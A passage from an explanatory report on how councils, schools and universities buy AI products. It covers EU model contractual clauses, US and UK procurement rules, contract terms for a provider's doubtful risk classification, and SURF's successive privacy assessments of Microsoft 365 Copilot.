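| During the contract | 2% | €1,200 |
| At renewal | 10% | €6,000 |

With these figures, the provider would supply the account before the award, refuse it during the contract and supply it again at renewal.

After signing, the council can't simply rewrite the contract. EU law restricts major changes to a public contract without a new tender, because other companies might have bid on the new terms. The council can mainly demand what the contract already promises and what the law requires, though it can still restrict how its own staff use the product.

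The council regains some bargaining power at renewal, though less than it had at the start, because staff have come to depend on the product. A short first term, a ban on automatic renewal and a review of alternatives a year before renewal all help. If the first term ends in early 2028, the Act's rules for Annex III systems will already apply, and the council can ask about the provider's registration before extending. The contract can also set earlier deadlines than the law, for example by requiring a provider that has until August 2030 to meet the high-risk requirements to do so by 2028.

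### What the main frameworks require

The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* come in a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for other AI. They are voluntary and bind a provider only if the buyer puts them in the contract. The full version, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), requires the provider to run a quality management system, assess the product's conformity itself and cooperate with a yearly audit. The Finnish text of the light version, *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten* (2025), omits these three duties but keeps most of the rest, including risk management, documentation, logs and human oversight.

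Both versions require the provider to test the product before delivery against measures and thresholds set in advance, and to do so in the buyer's own environment if asked. They leave the required accuracy blank for the buyer to fill in. A council that forgets to fill it in can require a test but has no agreed accuracy level to hold the provider to.

The light version is stricter than the full version in two places, at least in the Finnish text. It requires the provider to help with a fundamental rights assessment and to help explain individual decisions, while both clauses are optional in the full version. This may be because the AI Act already covers both subjects for high-risk systems.

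The clauses don't make a complete contract. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the introduction to an earlier version listed liability, payment and applicable law as not covered. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells criticises the 2025 version's commentary for not properly explaining how to fit the clauses into the other contract documents.

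IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the public buying process from defining the problem, through evaluating the vendor and the product, to negotiating and monitoring the contract.

American federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 alongside its rules on high-impact AI. It has applied to new AI contracts since about October 2025. Agencies must stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. They should also avoid depending on one vendor and get notice before a vendor adds AI features. A December 2025 memorandum requires agencies buying large language models to obtain documents such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, proposed a standard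 AI clause with stricter rules on government data and incident reporting. Neither the memoranda nor the proposed clause binds states, counties or school districts.

British councils have to follow the equality duty from the *Bridges* case and the Procurement Act 2023, which has no rules specific to AI. The Cabinet Office's Procurement Policy Note 017 of February 2025 suggests asking bidders whether they use AI to write their bids or deliver the service. The note is for central government, but councils may choose to follow it.

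| Framework | Main content | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk clauses | Tests, documents, quality management, conformity assessment, audits | Buyers and providers that put them in a contract |
| EU light clauses | Tests, documents, logs | Buyers and providers that put them in a contract |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | Steps for evaluating vendors and monitoring contracts | Buyers that adopt it |
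| M-25-22 | Control of data, protection from lock-in, notice of new AI features | US federal agencies |
| UK Policy Note 017 | Questions about AI in bids and services | Central government |

The Ada Lovelace Institute examined how British councils buy AI in two reports published in autumn 2024. It reviewed 16 laws, policies and guidance documents and found that none clearly told councils how to buy AI in the public interest. The documents used terms such as fairness without defining them consistently. The institute recommended a national taskforce to help councils. Neither the Procurement Act, which came into force after the reports, nor the 2025 policy note gives councils a method for checking a provider's risk label.

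### Clauses for a doubtful label

The most useful part of the EU clauses here is their definition of a product's intended purpose. The AI Act leaves this to the provider, but both versions of the clauses define it as the use the public organisation intends, together with what the provider states in its instructions and sales material. The council can therefore write "reading the summary before setting hours of care" into the annex, and the provider has to test the product for that use.

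A provider that signs the annex will also find it hard to argue later that the council changed the product's purpose and so took over the provider's role under Article 25. If the provider refuses to sign, the council learns before the purchase that the label doesn't fit its use. A council that copies the clauses should correct the definition, which refers to Annex B, on data sets, instead of Annex A, where the description of the purpose belongs. It should also add that the annex prevails if the brochure contradicts it.

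The clauses leave several other gaps.

| What the council needs | What both EU versions contain | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| A warranted classification | Nothing | The class, the reasons and a remedy if it is wrong |
| Test access | Tests by the provider | An account for the council's own tests, including after updates |
| Notice of model changes | Updated documents after a substantial modification | 30 days' notice, with the old version still available |
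| Incident reports | Notice if the product breaches the clauses | A deadline, and reports of similar errors at other customers |
| Exit | Logs and the council's data | A right to leave without penalty if the class changes |
| Indemnity | Claims over intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights | Claims that result from a wrong classification |

In a warranted classification, the provider promises that the product is not high-risk for the uses listed in the annex and attaches its dated reasons. It also promises to tell the council if it changes the classification or an authority disagrees with it. If the product turns out to be high-risk for those uses, the provider must either make it comply at its own expense or refund the council and help it move to another product. A provider can fairly limit the promise to the listed uses and to the law on the date of signature, but refusing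 to promise anything about the label is a warning sign.

A change of the underlying model may not count as a "substantial modification" under the clauses, which cover only changes that affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notice clause should therefore name model changes. Sanchez-Graells reports in *More model contractual AI clauses* that the model clauses from the Society for Computers and Law, a British association, include a duty to return to an earlier version if the AI malfunctions. He also points out that most of the main duties depend on "Good Industry Practice", a term that needs further explanation. A council buying a summariser would do better to write down the error rate it expects.

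Providers' incident reports should include faults found at other customers, because one fault can affect all of them. Fox News reported that from 21 January 2026 a bug made Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarise emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, including some with confidentiality labels that companies use to keep automated systems out. A single council might never have noticed the bug, but it would have wanted to hear about it as soon as Microsoft knew.

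The indemnity in the EU clauses would probably not help a council sued by a resident who lost overnight care because an AI summary left out a fall. A broader indemnity would still be limited by the contract's liability cap and the provider's ability to pay. If the cap is one year's fees of €30,000, the provider will cover little of a €250,000 loss. The council can ask for a higher cap for losses caused by wrong classification. It can also ask for proof of insurance, because an uninsured start-up that goes bankrupt, as AllHere did, will pay nothing.

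### When the light clauses are the wrong choice

The light clauses are for AI that isn't high-risk under the Act, so a buyer that trusts the provider's label will choose them automatically. That choice would then limit how thoroughly the buyer may check whether the label is right. The council should instead choose clauses based on its own risk rating. If social workers may set hours from the page alone, the council needs the high-risk version.

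The main right a buyer loses under the light version is the right to audit. Under the full version, the buyer can audit the provider once a year and after any substantial modification, which includes inspecting its premises, interviewing its staff and publishing the conclusions. The buyer pays for the auditor. It normally also covers the provider's reasonable costs, unless the audit reveals a breach. Under the light version, the buyer can ask for all information needed to show compliance, but it must rely on what the provider sends.

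A small provider may refuse to carry out a conformity assessment for a product it considers exempt, or raise its price to cover the work. The council could then use the light version of the clauses and add the audit right and notice of model changes. This would give the council most of what it needs to check the summariser, at a lower cost to the provider. Signing the high-risk clauses doesn't by itself put a product in the Act's high-risk class, so a provider can accept them without admitting that its label is wrong.

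Even the light version may be too much for minor uses. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* gives the example of a tool that drafts marketing content for staff who check it and remain responsible for it. The school could reasonably use the light version if pupils only revise with the study assistant, but not if teachers use its predicted grades to place pupils.

### Free tools, pilots and new features

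Many AI products reach staff without a tender. In 2026 the full EU tender rules generally apply to a council's software purchases of €216,000 or more, and national rules for cheaper purchases are often simpler. A teacher can sign up for a free tool in two minutes by accepting terms that nobody at the school has read. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that unapproved tools can lead to data leaks, legal breaches and disruptions that go unnoticed, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Europese waakhond waarschuwt voor risico's van shadow AI*.

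A price threshold is a poor way to decide which products need checking. A council could require a one-page check for any tool, paid or free, that receives personal records or informs a decision about a person. Data protection law requires a written agreement with any company that processes residents' data on the council's behalf, even if the company charges nothing.

Free pilots are harder to refuse because they seem to involve no commitment, but after three months staff may have hundreds of summaries in their files and not want to stop using the product. The council should give every pilot an end date, a pass mark and a limit on which decisions staff may make with the product, and should tell the provider in writing that a successful pilot doesn't guarantee a purchase.

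Suppliers can also add AI functions to software that an organisation already has. Microsoft rolled out Copilot Chat to all users of NHS.net Connect, the English health service's email and collaboration platform, as part of their existing licences, according to NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment*. A buyer that receives AI this way has not chosen it through a tender, the stage at which it would have had the most bargaining power. It can still keep a feature switched off where the software allows this, and at the next renewal it can require new AI functions to stay off until it approves them.

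The threat to leave is weak when an organisation depends on one supplier for almost everything. In *Can universities still free themselves from the grip of Big Tech?*, van den Beukel quotes the law professor Natali Helberger's estimate that the University of Amsterdam is "almost 90 per cent dependent" on a single American technology company. A spokesman for SURF, the Dutch education sector's IT cooperative, was reluctant to give a figure but agreed that most office software comes from the United States.

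### Can a small school or council do this?

A primary school with one part-time IT coordinator can't run a tender with a 200-case test and negotiate six extra clauses. Advice that only large cities can follow leaves most pupils and residents unprotected. SLBdiensten's *Onderzoek security- en governanceoplossingen en AI* (January 2026), a survey of Dutch schools, found that capacity and complexity were bigger obstacles than technology, and that schools wanted clear assessments.

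Organisations can share much of the work of reviewing a product. Suppose a review costs €20,000, of which €15,000 covers the legal class, the provider's evidence and general tests, which are the same for everyone, and €5,000 covers each council's own use. If 30 councils work separately, they pay €600,000. If they share the common part, they pay €165,000, or €5,500 each. In the earlier example, a review prevented €150,000 of harm if the product was mislabelled. At €5,500, each council's review would pay for itself if the label had more than about a 4% chance of being wrong, compared with 13% at €20,000.

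A group of buyers also has more bargaining power, because a provider willing to lose one school may not want to lose a whole sector. Providers benefit too, since they can answer one set of questions instead of 30 separate sets.

### SURF's assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot

SURF belongs to Dutch universities, colleges and research institutes. Its representatives Gelpke, Brugman and Kornilova (2026) explain in *EDPB DPIA Template consultation* that SURF staff carry out data protection impact assessments of services that many members use. SURF negotiates improvements for the sector, and members use the results as a reference for their own assessments. The Dutch data protection authority has endorsed the approach.

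In 2024 SURF and the consultancy Privacy Company examined the paid education version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. SURF published 213 pages of findings that December. They included four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to Computable. The four high risks were:

- Microsoft did not make clear which personal data it collected about people's use of Copilot.
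- People who asked for their data received incomplete and incomprehensible answers.
- Microsoft kept diagnostic data, which records how the software is used and performs, for too long.
- Copilot was likely to produce wrong or incomplete personal data, and users might trust it too much to notice.

SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being. The VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) passed the same advice to school boards. However, the assessment covered only employees and adult students, because Microsoft didn't sell this version of Copilot for minors.

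SURF negotiated alongside the Dutch government's team for dealing with large software suppliers. According to *Microsoft Update*, a post by de Ranitz on the company's website, Microsoft believed it had dealt with the four concerns before a target date of 4 April 2025. Its evidence on accuracy included a new ISO 42001 certificate, which doesn't show how often Copilot is wrong. Microsoft also argued that customers share the responsibility and have to teach users that Copilot predicts text.

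SURF had Privacy Company test Microsoft Copilot again. Privacy Company intercepted the product's network traffic and found 208 types of telemetry event (automatic messages about how people use the software), according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. In one test, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, but all five entries referred to the same article.

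Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education*, published in September 2025, found two medium and nine low risks. Microsoft had published more documentation and explained why some fields were empty when people asked for their data. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data and Microsoft's retention of diagnostic data for 18 months. Microsoft had promised interface changes to encourage users to check answers, but it hadn't introduced them yet and kept the details confidential. It had also added a filter for "workplace harms" but published only four sentences about its purpose.

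SURF dropped its general advice against Copilot and told institutions to use it with restraint and weigh the risks of each type of use. They had to write clear policies, monitor the quality of work done with Copilot and block its access to the Bing search engine. Some risks counted as low only if institutions took these measures. SURF also warned that it could raise the medium risks back to high if Microsoft did too little.

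| Published | Result | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones | Don't use it for now |
| September 2025 | Two medium and nine low risks | Limited use with precautions |
| May 2026 | Two medium risks remain | Unchanged |

The last row follows Microsoft's account in Kimmijser (2026), *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*. The company emphasises that responsible use "continues to be possible" and that the four high risks have been reduced. But the same two medium risks remained after another round of talks, and Microsoft still kept diagnostic data for up to 18 months.

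Joint negotiation seems to have worked best where Microsoft could satisfy SURF by explaining more. It achieved less where Microsoft would have had to store less data or make a language model reliably accurate. Even so, a single college would have struggled to commission more than 200 pages of technical analysis twice, or to get a senior Microsoft executive to respond to it. Microsoft has said the improvements benefit all its commercial customers, so organisations outside the Netherlands may also have gained.

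Other suppliers have responded too. For more than 30 Dutch institutions, SURF commissioned an assessment of TOPdesk, a platform for handling service requests. The assessment found nine high risks, six of which came from the platform's design. The supplier began to address those six before the final report was ready, according to Privacy Company's *DPIA on TOPdesk* (2026).

### What a shared assessment cannot settle

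The other three risks applied only to institutions that use TOPdesk to process especially sensitive data. A shared assessor can identify such a risk but can't know which institutions have it. Gelpke and colleagues therefore write that a reference assessment can't replace the specific assessments institutions must make themselves.

SURF's ratings also concern data protection, not the AI Act's risk classes, so a medium rating doesn't mean a college may use Copilot to choose students. Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) points to admissions and job applications as possible problems and suggests that institutions allowing Copilot may have to make exceptions for some departments. The school with the study assistant would learn even less from SURF's work, because its pupils are aged 11 to 16.

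In autumn 2026 two Dutch institutions made opposite decisions about Copilot. Kuipers (2026) reports in *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* that the University of Twente announced a pilot of the advanced version for 250 employees. Its security chief knew that SURF still saw privacy risks, but cited the thorough assessment and strong demand, and thought it better to provide the tool safely than to hold it back. Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences had made Copilot available because it came with the college's Microsoft 365 package, but later restricted its use. Its IT director told van Gameren (2026), in *Ik vraag dit voor een vriend*, that because of changes in the terms and functions, the college could no longer vouch sufficiently for safe use.

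Both decisions can be sensible, because the two institutions apparently used different versions of Copilot and SURF had assessed only the paid one. Rotterdam is preparing to introduce EduGenAI, an AI environment that SURF is developing with national partners and plans to scale up from January 2027. SURF is assessing Microsoft's product while building an alternative, which is a reason to read SURF's methods as well as its conclusions. Its published reports make that fairly easy.

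Institutions also have to carry out the measures required under a shared assessment. According to a Flemish Parliament document, the Flemish data protection supervisor recently asked some 30 schools whether they had taken the mandatory measures from an assessment of Google Workspace. If SURF rates a risk as low on condition that colleges block web search, the rating is wrong for any college that leaves web search on.

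Another weakness of joint testing is that every buyer misses the same faults. If 30 councils test a summariser separately and each has a 20% chance of finding a hidden fault, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one finds it. A single shared test with a 70% chance of finding the fault is more likely to miss it. Separate tests help the other councils only if the council that finds the fault tells them, and few organisations publish their results. SURF asks institutions that use Copilot to send it copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data. Councils that share a summariser could do the same with every serious omission their social workers find.
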